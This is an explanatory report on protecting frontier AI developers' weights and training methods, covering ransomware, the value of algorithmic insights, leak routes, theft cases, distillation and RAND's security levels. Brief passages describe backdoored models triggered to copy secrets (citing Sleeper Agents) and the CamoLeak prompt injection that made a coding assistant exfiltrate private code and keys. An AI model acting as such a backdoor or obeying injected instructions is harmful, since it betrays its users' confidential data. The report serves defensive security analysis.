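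When its investigation ended in June, Mercor (2026) said that the effect on customers' information was "very limited" because many customers work on their own platforms. It also said that all frontier labs had increased their work with it in recent months. Two weeks later, Dina (2026) wrote in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach. These accounts are hard to reconcile, though Meta may have returned, or Mercor may not count it as a frontier lab. Mercor was by then discussing a valuation of $20 billion, double its level the previous October, so the breach does not seem to have deterred investors much.

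Neither of Mercor's June statements mentions a ransom demand or a payment. If the company's explanation is right, the best-protected customers were those who already kept their data on their own platforms before the attack.

### How many victims pay

Published payment rates range from under 9% to almost half, largely because researchers count different victims.

| Source of the figure | Victims counted | Share that paid |
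|---|---|---|
| Ransomnews, January to August 2026 | Those whose decision became public | Just under 9% |
| Coveware, second quarter of 2026 | Its clients, all cases | 19% |
| Coveware, second quarter of 2026 | Its clients, data theft only | 15% |
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Victims worldwide | 28% |
| Sophos, 2026 | Survey respondents whose data attackers had encrypted | 48% |

The lowest figure, from DCOD's *Ransomware : moins de 10 % des victimes paient la rançon* (2026), is probably too low, because victims who pay have good reason to keep quiet. Coveware's clients have sought professional help, which may make them less likely to pay. Sophos leaves out victims who suffered only data theft, and victims whose systems have stopped working are under more pressure to pay. DCOD reports a similar pattern among gangs, with nearly 19% of victims paying Akira, which tends to lock machines completely.

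Falling payment rates haven't clearly reduced criminals' income. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that Chainalysis counted about $820 million in ransomware payments in 2025, compared with $892 million in 2024, and expects the 2025 total to reach $900 million as it identifies more payments. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) reports an average payment of just over $1 million and a median of $400,000 in the third quarter of 2026.

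In the second quarter the average payment was $1.88 million and the median was $150,000, because a few law firms paid large sums to keep stolen client records private. An AI developer might resemble those firms more than a typical victim, since much of its value also depends on secrecy. But none of the figures covers threats to publish a frontier model's weights.

### Do market incentives take care of availability?

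IAPS argues that they do, because outages cost a company revenue and damage its relationships with customers. Its example of a threat to availability is a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a data centre with traffic. The argument works well there, because the company can see how much an outage costs it.

Deliberate destruction is different because a company can neglect its backups for years without losing a customer, and the measures that keep a service online may not help against it. For example, a storage system that automatically mirrors every change to a second site will also mirror a deletion.

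Businesses outside AI have had the same incentives for decades, with mixed results. DCOD credits protected backups with much of the fall in ransom payments, and Coveware's specialist agrees, though Coveware's owner sells such backups. But Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* found that 56% of attacks encrypted data, up from 50% a year earlier, and that recovery cost an average of $1.7 million before any ransom. Larger organisations did better, but only 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000 employees stopped the attack before encryption or extortion. The survey covers companies much smaller than the leading AI developers.

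A developer with $216 million at stake in one training run has a strong reason to pay for good backups, so IAPS is probably right that protecting availability needs less public money than protecting integrity. The incentive is weaker where other people bear the loss. If a model disappears for three months, the developer loses the model's revenue but may not have to compensate a hospital or government office that depended on it.

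## What algorithmic insights are worth to a thief

AI developers feared losing training methods in the Mercor breach. Such methods are harder to price than a finished model because their value depends on who steals them and how soon the thief would have worked them out anyway.

### What counts as an insight

In RAND's July 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system, for example by making it more capable or cheaper to run. The definition covers both ideas and the code that implements them. It excludes weights, raw datasets and public knowledge, unless a company has turned that knowledge into a private implementation.

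RAND sorts insights by the stage at which developers use them, and its examples are all public now. One pre-training example is the 2022 "Chinchilla" result, in which DeepMind researchers found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. They arrived at the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues later used. A post-training example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training on people's ratings described earlier. At the inference stage, when a finished model answers users, developers can use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them together. This is faster than having the large model write each token in turn.

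Six properties affect how exposed an insight is and how much a thief would want it.

| Property | Affects | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Exposure | A thief can memorise a short idea but not a large software system |
| Number of people with access | Exposure | Each extra person is another possible source |
| Medium | Exposure | A thief may need to reach code, documents or people |
| Visibility from outside | Exposure | Rivals can infer some methods from a model's behaviour |
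| Transferability | Value | A method that works on many kinds of model is worth more |
| Shelf life | Value | The advantage ends when rivals find the method or a better one |

One insight can exist in several media at once, and a thief needs only one of them. The most valuable insights are not always the hardest to steal. The Chinchilla ratio fits in a sentence and applies to many models, so before publication it would have been valuable and easy to pass on.

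### A lead measured in computing power

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls each year. If it falls by a factor of *g* every year, a developer whose methods are *t* years ahead can match a rival with *gᵗ* times as much computing power.

RAND uses a threefold yearly gain, which comes from a 2024 study of language models led by Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI. At that rate, a nine-month lead is worth about 2.3 times the computing power (3^0.75). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) later estimated a sixfold gain, which would make the same lead worth about 3.8 times the computing power.

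The training run in the earlier example costs $216 million. A rival whose methods were nine months behind would have to spend about $490 million to get an equally good model at the threefold rate, or about $830 million at the sixfold rate. Stealing the methods would save it the difference on that run, provided it could afford the $216 million the run would still cost.

These figures assume that the thief gets everything responsible for the lead. Methods that account for only half of the nine months would be worth about 1.5 times the computing power at the threefold rate. A rich rival could also expand its computing power instead of stealing. RAND reports that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, and a developer expanding at that pace gains a factor of 2.3 in about six months.

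### How fast algorithms improve

The yearly rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues combined scores from 38 tests into one measure of capability, then used three families of Llama models to estimate how capability rises with computing power. Their estimates of the yearly gain ranged from 1 to 50 times, reflecting both differences between the families and statistical uncertainty. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, including post-training, and an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. Its author, who also worked on the threefold and sixfold estimates, says the guess might change from one day to the next.

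Some estimates are lower. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, extrapolated from small experiments and estimated a gain of about 2.1 times a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They measured a gain of 1.57 times a year, though they think some improvements make little difference at such small sizes.

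The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least computing power any developer had used to reach each level of ability, and estimates a yearly gain of 16 to 60 times. In comments on the full version of the post, a reader objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. When the author removed both, the range narrowed only to 16 to 44 times. But the gains at individual levels of ability ranged from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year, so the method is clearly unstable.

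| Source | Basis | Yearly gain | Worth of a nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small training runs | 1.57 times | 1.4 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1 times | 1.7 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Test scores of leading models | 6 times | 3.8 times |
| Epoch AI | Judgement based on several studies | 10 times | 5.6 times |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level of ability | 16 to 60 times | 8 to 22 times |

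MIRI's figures are a poor guide to the value of a stolen secret. They describe how quickly followers cheaply reproduce what a leader has already done, and followers can do that partly by training on answers from the leader's models. If followers catch up that fast without stealing anything, few leads will last nine months.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

A single yearly rate also hides differences between large and small developers. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level. Most of the other improvements they tested gave less than a twofold gain each, and those gains did not grow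 as models got larger.

Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023, they estimated that one unit of computing could do what would have taken about 3,360 units with 2012 methods. The move to transformers and the Chinchilla rebalancing accounted for 88% of that improvement on a logarithmic scale. They suggest that a decade of progress may have made training tiny models only about 20 times more efficient. At that rate, roughly 1.3 times a year, a nine-month lead would be equivalent to only about a quarter more computing power.

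No real thief would train models that small, since a modern GPU could do the arithmetic in under a minute. The results must also be extrapolated a long way to apply to large models. Epoch AI points out that the largest experiments used about 10^18 arithmetic operations, while the 2023 runs used more than 10,000 times as many. Still, the general finding implies that a thief with little computing power may gain little from a stolen method that works very well for its owner.

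The value of a method also depends on what the thief already uses. The two largest gains, from transformers and Chinchilla, are public and so no longer worth stealing. New methods can also overlap with old ones. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested, the total gain was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold gain they would have got by multiplying the separate gains.

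*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Computing power explained 80–90% of the performance of the best ones. Among smaller models, however, some developers needed up to 61 times less computing power than others to get the same score on a multiple-choice test. A thief who wants a good small model might gain a lot from an efficient developer's methods.

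But Mertens and colleagues count high-quality datasets, larger "teacher" models and engineering skill as part of a developer's advantage. A thief who stole only a description of the method would get none of these. Efficiency also varied about 41-fold between models from the same developer, even after the researchers allowed for release date and computing power. Some of those models were probably specialised, but the variation suggests that knowing a company's general approach isn't enough to reproduce its best results.

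### A working model or a better way to build one

A thief can run stolen weights at once, but must train a model to benefit from a stolen method. The method can then improve every later model the thief builds. RAND gives the example of someone who learned about reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it. That person would not have gained a model to run, but could have made each of their own models much more useful.

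A stolen model soon falls behind. If each year algorithms improve threefold and training runs grow fivefold, the leading developers have the equivalent of 15 times as much computing power after a year. Stolen methods also go out of date, but the thief's researchers can build on them.

The lead calculation also leaves out a benefit to a thief with a large research programme, who would learn from stolen results which ideas work at scale and which to avoid. Some ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, and developers have to run expensive experiments to find out which to keep. But a stolen method that had never been tried at scale might be worthless.

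Like stolen methods, stolen weights can help a thief build new models. The weights reveal some of the methods used to make them, and the thief can use the stolen model to write training data for another one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early small model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. This kind of copying helps a thief catch up but doesn't by itself produce a model better than the teacher.

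### Do stolen methods make the weights unnecessary?

Stolen methods can substitute for a stolen model only if the thief has enough chips, suitable data and skilled staff to build an equivalent one. The methods must also account for most of the victim's advantage, and the thief must be able to wait months for a result.

Chips are the hardest requirement to get around. Suppose a thief has a tenth of the victim's computing power and methods that are nine months behind. At the threefold rate, the thief has the equivalent of about 4.4% of the victim's resources. Stealing every method would raise that to 10%. If its computing power stayed the same, the thief would still need 25 months of algorithmic progress to match the victim's present model, or 15 months at the sixfold rate. Stealing the weights would give it that model immediately.

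Data may be almost as important. In Patel and Han's experiments, better data accounted for a 12-fold gain between 2019 and 2025, and better model designs for a 3.7-fold gain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) likewise attributes most of what people call algorithmic progress to data. Some improvements in data are easy to copy, since a thief could run a stolen data filter on a public web archive. But OpenAI and Anthropic also spend billions of dollars on data, and a thief would have to steal the private data too or buy a substitute.

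A criminal gang meets almost none of these conditions and would gain more from stealing the weights, or from selling the methods to someone who can use them. A small company could use certain post-training methods, because it can apply them to models that anyone can download. Epoch AI cites estimates that individual techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. RAND is particularly concerned about these methods because a small team could use them to make a public model more dangerous.

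That leaves rival frontier developers and companies that a powerful state might support, for whom the claim is plausible. They have the chips and staff, and they may prefer a method they can quietly adopt over a stolen model they could never openly sell. They would still have reasons to want the weights, if only to check their own work against a model they know performs well.

Even these thieves gain less if they would have discovered the method independently. If a rival would have found a method in nine months and needs three months to get the stolen version working, it gains six months. At the threefold rate, six months is worth 1.7 times the computing power, compared with 2.3 times for the full nine months. At the sixfold rate, the figures are 2.4 and 3.8. Nobody appears to have measured how long rivals usually take to rediscover a secret method.

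The gap between the leading companies gives a rough indication. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 points of one another on their scale, while the best score was rising by 0.55 points a year, so the whole group was within about four months' progress. Companies may keep their best methods out of released models, and computing power also affects the scores, but an estimate of a nine-month lead over the closest rival looks too high.

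### What DeepSeek did without much of a head start

In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept the details of the training private, but anyone could see that the approach worked. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model. According to RAND, R1 and the earlier DeepSeek-V3 rivalled leading American models on several tests, using about a tenth of the computing power and budget.

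DeepSeek combined published ideas with its own. V3 uses a mixture of experts, a design Google researchers described in 2017, in which only part of the network processes each token. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text. Millidge counts latent attention among the larger recent changes in model design. The case can therefore be explained without theft, and it is a good example of how quickly a capable company can follow a rival that has shown what is possible.

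DeepSeek's widely quoted $5.6 million, however, covers the computing for V3's final training run and excludes the earlier research and experiments. RAND cites outside estimates that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware, about 90 times as much. Mertens and colleagues found DeepSeek only 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, well short of the best company in their data.

Someone who stole DeepSeek's methods would have saved some of the cost of the experiments but still needed the hardware and the people to use it. They would also have had to use the methods quickly, because DeepSeek published technical reports on both models.

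## How algorithmic insights leak

DeepSeek chose to publish its methods. A developer that wants to keep a method secret still has to let its own staff use it, so the method ends up in code, documents, messages and people's heads.

### The 44 vectors

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sorted their 44 attack vectors into the same nine categories as RAND's 2024 list of ways to steal weights. They describe 38 of the vectors as carried over from that list and six as new.

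| Category | Weights, 2024 | Insights, 2026 | Marked as new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | None |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 3 | None |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 2 | None |
| Bypassing the security system altogether | 3 | 2 | None |
| AI-specific vectors | 5 | 5 | Poisoning a model so that it leaks insights |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 9 | External surveillance, internal surveillance |
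| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 9 | Shoulder surfing |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 4 | None |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 | Elicitation, former employees |

RAND must have merged some of the 38 vectors on its 2024 list and split or added others, rather than keeping all 38 and adding six. The first four categories shrank from 15 vectors to 10, while the nontrivial access category grew from three to nine, with only two marked as new. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how much the danger differs, since anyone compiling a list can count one technique as three.

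The six new vectors are more informative. Five of them could capture a short idea but could not carry away terabytes of weights. Elicitation means drawing information out of someone in an apparently ordinary conversation. Former employees take what they know with them. External surveillance uses cameras or microphones outside a building, internal surveillance uses devices hidden inside it, and shoulder surfing means reading somebody's screen in person.

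The sixth is more elaborate. An attacker poisons a model's training data so that, when the developer uses the model internally, a trigger makes it copy secrets to a less protected place. Security staff at leading AI companies told RAND that this worried them. RAND's only example is *Sleeper Agents*, whose models wrote vulnerable code but didn't steal anything. Hu and colleagues backdoored agents that issue commands, which is closer to the threat, but nobody has reported such an attack on a real developer.

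### What twenty experts thought

RAND consulted 20 specialists. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed in their own time. RAND also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The specialists judged whether each vector was feasible for each of RAND's five classes of attacker.

They worried most about human intelligence, including spies who recruit or blackmail staff and employees who unknowingly give something away at a conference or a party. They considered several attack vectors feasible even for amateurs (OC1), including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, tricking staff, former employees and compromised software libraries. According to RAND, such attacks require little skill because they depend mainly on the defender's mistakes. They considered tampering with hardware before delivery much harder for the two weakest classes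 of attacker.

The five-point ratings are less precise than they look. The experts gave yes-or-no answers, which RAND added up and converted into scores from 1 to 5. A score of 5 therefore probably means that nearly all the experts thought an attack could work, not that they thought it would nearly always work. RAND also asked whether such attacks were feasible, not how often they happen.

A different panel of experts might have ranked the threats differently. Three of the experts specialised in human intelligence attacks and only one in AI research. Most of those from the intelligence world thought advanced physical security was essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that it was worth the money. RAND refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about dividing secrets into compartments and contains no scores, so outsiders can't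 see which votes were close.

### One recipe in four places

RAND imagines a company called FrontierOrg, where one team has found a recipe for training models with much less computing power than competitors need. Dr Chen, who works on another team, wants to know how the recipe depends on the choice of data. A colleague pastes the full recipe, including its settings and the analysis behind it, into a Slack channel that dozens of employees can read. Dr Chen downloads it to her laptop.

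The recipe now exists in several forms, and each is vulnerable to different attacks.

| Form | What a thief gets | Some ways to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Code in a repository | A working version | A stolen login, a malicious library, an AI assistant with broad access |
| Internal analysis | The reasons the recipe works | A badly configured folder, a forgotten copy, a stolen laptop |
| Chat message | The essentials, already summarised | Any channel member's account, or the company that runs the chat service |
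| A researcher's memory | The idea and the judgement to apply it | Elicitation, bribery, blackmail, a job offer |

Sharing the recipe in a large channel greatly increases the risk of a leak. If 40 people can read it and each independently has a 1% chance a year of losing control of their account, there is a 33% chance that an intruder gets into at least one account that year. With five readers, the chance would be about 5%. Deleting the message later wouldn't remove the copy on Dr Chen's laptop, and without access records FrontierOrg couldn't find out how many other copies existed. Suppliers may hold copies too, which is why AI developers worried about the Mercor breach.

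Some of these forms are more useful to a thief than others. Someone who hears about the recipe at a dinner still has to write the code and find settings that work, while a thief who steals the code can run it but may not understand which parts matter or how to adapt it to different chips. The difference hardly matters for a small change to a training formula, but for a large training pipeline, having the code is far more useful than having heard it described.

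Insights held in people's memory are the hardest to control because a company can't delete them or take them back. RAND's notes for analysing the workshop describe insights as ideas that people can share in a 30-minute call. The notes also count knowledge of what doesn't work as an insight, and a researcher can pass that on without copying any files.

### Talking, watching and listening

Elicitation works because the target doesn't know it is happening. The attacker might pose as a fellow researcher, an investor or a recruiter, start with something the target can discuss freely, and then steer the conversation towards the detail they want. One well-known technique is to say something slightly wrong and wait for the target to correct it.

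AI researchers are promising targets for spies who draw out secrets in conversation, because their field has a strong tradition of open discussion and many of them meet at the same conferences. They may also be unsure which details their employer considers secret. RAND gives no example of a spy extracting a training method this way, but such conversations leave little evidence.

The evidence is better on how easily visitors can read other people's screens. In a 2016 experiment by the Ponemon Institute, which RAND cites, testers tried to collect sensitive information by sight at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and almost half took less than 15 minutes. The experiment's sponsor, 3M, sells privacy filters for screens. The testers were also looking for any sensitive business information rather than AI research, and recognising a valuable line of training code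 would take more knowledge than recognising a list of passwords.

Spies have long used hidden microphones. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a listening device, which the Americans didn't find until 1952. Modern meeting rooms already contain microphones and cameras, so an attacker doesn't always have to plant a device. In 2018, researchers disclosed flaws in a widely used brand of room-control panel that could have let intruders listen in. In 2021, attackers broke into the security-camera company Verkada and viewed some of its customers' video.

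Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have even recovered speech from high-speed video of a crisp packet, which vibrated slightly as people spoke, though a spy would usually find it easier to compromise a phone. None of these cases involved an AI developer, but they show that the techniques work in offices, where AI researchers also discuss their work.

### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

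In the best-documented theft of AI secrets, Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, uploaded confidential files from Google's network to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, and the evidence at his trial covered more than 2,000 pages. According to the indictment, he pasted material into the Notes app on his work laptop and converted it to PDFs before uploading it, which helped him avoid detection.

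Ding was also looking for opportunities in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that a few months after the uploads began, a young technology company called Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, without telling Google. That November he circulated a document that referred to Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while he was in China, he had an intern use his Google badge so that he would appear to be in the office.

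In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The jurors deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the trade-secret convictions.

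On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison minus one day. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. The usual range was zero to six months, but the judge thought that too lenient, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding must also pay the more than $189,000 that Google claimed in restitution, plus a fine. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports the fine as $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports it as $2,500. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

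The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. They were mostly about the machines used for training, and nobody has suggested that Ding took a recipe for one of Google's language models. RAND's definition of an insight would probably cover the coordinating software, since it makes training more efficient, but not every chip design.

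RAND cites Ding's indictment as an example of the risk from former employees, but he copied the files while he still worked at Google. He finished uploading them more than seven months before he left, so checks on his final day would have come too late. He also didn't need to be especially skilful. In the August ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), although at sentencing he described it as systematic and brazen. RAND puts insiders in the same class as professional criminal gangs because robust protection against either takes similar investment. Insiders have less money and expertise than the gangs, but they start with access, as Ding did.

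### The OpenAI forum

Much less is known about an intrusion at OpenAI in early 2023. The New York Times reported in July 2024, citing two unnamed people, that a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging systems and taken details from an online forum where employees discussed the design of its technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models.

OpenAI's executives told staff and the board about a hacker's theft in April 2023, but they didn't tell the public or the FBI. They reportedly thought that the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government, and no information about customers or partners had been stolen. Nobody outside the company can judge how much damage the theft did, because the public accounts don't identify the methods that were discussed. The case illustrates how an intruder can learn about a model's design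 without gaining access to its weights.

### Anthony Levandowski and the weekly update

When an engineer leaves for a competitor, the former employer may allege much more than a court ever establishes. For example, Anthony Levandowski left Google's self-driving car project in 2016, and Uber bought his new company a few months later. Google's sister company Waymo then sued Uber, alleging that Levandowski had taken about 14,000 files and that Uber was using Waymo's secrets. Uber denied using the secrets. The companies settled in 2018, so no court decided whether Uber had used them.

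Prosecutors later charged Levandowski with 33 counts of stealing or trying to steal trade secrets. He pleaded guilty to one, which concerned an internal document that tracked the project's weekly progress. The judge called it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen" and sentenced him to 18 months in prison. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he also had to pay a $95,000 fine and about $756,500 in restitution to Waymo. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

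Waymo's claims went further than the established facts. Levandowski admitted stealing a progress report, but nobody proved that Uber built anything with it. A progress report can still be valuable, because a file small enough to email may reveal which problems a team has solved and which approaches it has dropped.

Neither Levandowski nor Ding stole a method for training a language model, and both cases were discovered because somebody found copied files. An engineer who takes only what they remember is much harder to prosecute. Their new employer may not know that an idea came from a competitor, and RAND points out that the engineer may not recognise it as a secret.

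### Internal AI assistants

Developers increasingly give their own staff AI tools that can search company code and documents. These tools can undermine access controls in two ways.

If a developer trains an assistant on its entire codebase, the assistant may reproduce a restricted technique for anyone who asks a related question. An employee working on an ordinary data loader could receive a suggestion copied from a secret training project without looking for it. The developer can't solve this by changing the permissions on the original files, because the assistant has already been trained on them.

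Other assistants look up files when they need them, which is risky when the assistant has wider access than the person using it. Suppose an employee can open 50 repositories and the assistant can open 1,000. Unless the assistant checks the employee's permissions before each search, the employee can obtain material from the other 950 by asking questions. An intruder who takes over the employee's account can do the same, and can ask the assistant to summarize what it finds.

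An assistant that enforces permissions perfectly can still leak secrets if an outsider can give it instructions. In 2025, security researchers demonstrated such an attack, which they called CamoLeak, on GitHub Copilot Chat. They used prompt injection to make the assistant extract source code and login keys from a victim's private repositories, which the victim had permission to view but the attacker did not.

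RAND cites CamoLeak as an example of assistant leakage. It shows that outsiders can use an assistant against its user, but not that colleagues are learning one another's secrets through AI tools. RAND's other example, poisoned coding assistants that suggested insecure code, isn't a leak. Staff at leading AI companies regard leakage between teams as a growing risk, and the mechanism is easy to understand, but RAND reports no case in which a developer lost an insight that way.

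### Training a rival on a model's answers

A competitor can learn a good deal from a model without breaking into anything. In distillation, it sends the model many thousands of prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In model extraction, it instead tries to recover the original model's weights or design from the answers. RAND's 2026 list includes extraction but has no separate entry for distillation, which was on the 2024 list.

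Extraction has had limited success against large models. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20 by sending ordinary queries. They also learned each network's width, which is the number of values it uses to represent each token internally. The recovered layer was a tiny part of each model, and the attack revealed nothing about how OpenAI had trained them.

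Distillation copies abilities more effectively, but it also leaves most of the method hidden.

| What a rival wants | What the answers reveal |
|---|---|
| Skill at a particular kind of task | A lot, if the rival collects enough good examples |
| Tone and habits of refusal | Nearly everything a user would notice |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Whatever the service displays, or a version the model writes on request |
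| The existence of a new approach | Sometimes enough to start copying it, as with reasoning models |
| Network design | A few measurements |
| Data filters, training settings and failed experiments | Almost nothing |

AI companies made several accusations of large-scale distillation in February 2026. Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini write out its full reasoning. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models.

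These accounts come from the companies themselves, which can see the traffic. Outsiders can't check how the companies identified the people behind it, and all three benefit if governments restrict their competitors. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much any rival's model improved.

Some of the prompts Anthropic described were more useful to a rival than ordinary questions. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had asked Claude to explain the reasoning behind finished answers, which would produce worked examples for training a reasoning model. It said DeepSeek had also asked Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria. A rival could use those grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, training its own model on Claude's judgement without knowing how Anthropic had trained Claude.

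If each of the campaigns' 16 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, or about 0.3% of the text used to pre-train the larger Olmo 3 model. That would be too little to replace pre-training but plenty for post-training, where the choice of examples matters more than the quantity. The rival would still need a capable model of its own to start from.

A rival that relies on distillation also has to keep collecting new answers from the models it copies. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

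## Protecting algorithmic insights and what it costs

A developer can make a method harder to steal by telling fewer people about it, but some of those left out could have made good use of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, each meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. The first two impose little burden, while the last two would change how researchers work, travel and talk to each other.

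### Why weight security comes first

Each insight level adds measures for insights to the corresponding weight level, so ISL1 consists of everything in WSL1 plus a few more measures. Many of the weight-level measures, such as multifactor authentication, protect the company's whole network, including its code and documents. Protecting the weights also protects some insights directly, because a thief can work out part of a model's design and training from its weights.

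A developer may still choose different security levels for its weights and its insights. RAND's example is a company that has WSL4 for weights but only ISL2 for insights, because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. This combination could suit a company that uses mostly public methods but has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

The scheme fits less well when a company wants strong protection only for its insights, because ISL4 includes the measures in WSL4. A company that gives its weights away but keeps its training methods secret might want this, and it could reasonably skip the measures that protect only weight files.

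### What each level adds

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Main additions for insights | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Test models kept off the public internet, software that watches for intruders | Very small |
| ISL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Sharing only with teams that need to know, managed phones and laptops, exit procedures | Small |
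| ISL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Secrecy labels, codewords, staff screening, monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Separate encryption keys, isolated networks, limits on travel and remote work | Severe |
| ISL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Cleared staff, no remote work, separate buildings and suppliers | Security comes before keeping work going |

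Linwei Ding's thefts from Google give a rough test of ISL3, the first level meant to stop insiders. ISL3 includes software that looks for sensitive data leaving the network and limits on copying text into unapproved apps, and either might have caught him. At ISL4, the operating system also marks every copy of text from a sensitive file and blocks it from unapproved destinations, so converting the text to a PDF, as Ding did, shouldn't disguise it. ISL4 also requires biometric checks in high-risk areas, which would have made it harder for an intern to use Ding's badge there.

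ISL4 intrudes considerably on employees' private lives. Employees with access to the most sensitive insights must report relationships that might expose them to pressure. Security staff review papers and blog posts that touch on secret work. People in powerful roles must take holidays, partly so that a stand-in might notice if they have been misusing their access.

ISL4 also includes "canary traps", in which the developer gives people slightly different versions of a secret document, such as a training recipe. If one version leaks, the developer knows whose copy it was. This seems risky for a recipe that people use, because an altered setting could spoil an honest colleague's experiment.

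At ISL5, RAND suggests limiting access to people cleared by a single country, with no routine sharing with foreign staff. A company that recruits worldwide could lose some of its best researchers as a result. Employees might have to live on site. The buildings alone can take years to construct and accredit, so RAND advises companies that may need ISL4 or ISL5 to start planning early. It also expects they would need government help.

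RAND is less confident about the top level than the others. It says an ISL4 system "can likely thwart" most of the relevant operations, but only that an ISL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. All five levels rest on expert judgement and published literature, and nobody appears to have tested them against real attackers. RAND also warns companies not to use them as a compliance checklist.

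### Dr Chen's question at each level

RAND's main tool for protecting insights is compartmentalization, which means dividing secrets into groups and giving each person access only to the groups they need. RAND's example is again Dr Chen of the imaginary FrontierOrg, who wanted to know only how the training recipe's efficiency depends on the choice of data.

| Level | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What an intruder using her account can reach |
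|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | She opens the training team's repository and reads the whole recipe | The recipe and every other team's insights |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the training team's leader, who sends a summary | Her own team's work and the summary |
| ISL3 | A researcher cleared for the recipe writes a summary without its techniques or settings and sends it through a monitored channel | The same, but unusual requests trigger an alert |
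| ISL4 | Two people approve the request, and her copy of the summary carries a unique hidden mark | The same, but investigators can trace a leaked copy |
| ISL5 | An administrator passes on her request, and staff deliver the answer by hand on a checked storage device | The same, with no network route to the other team |

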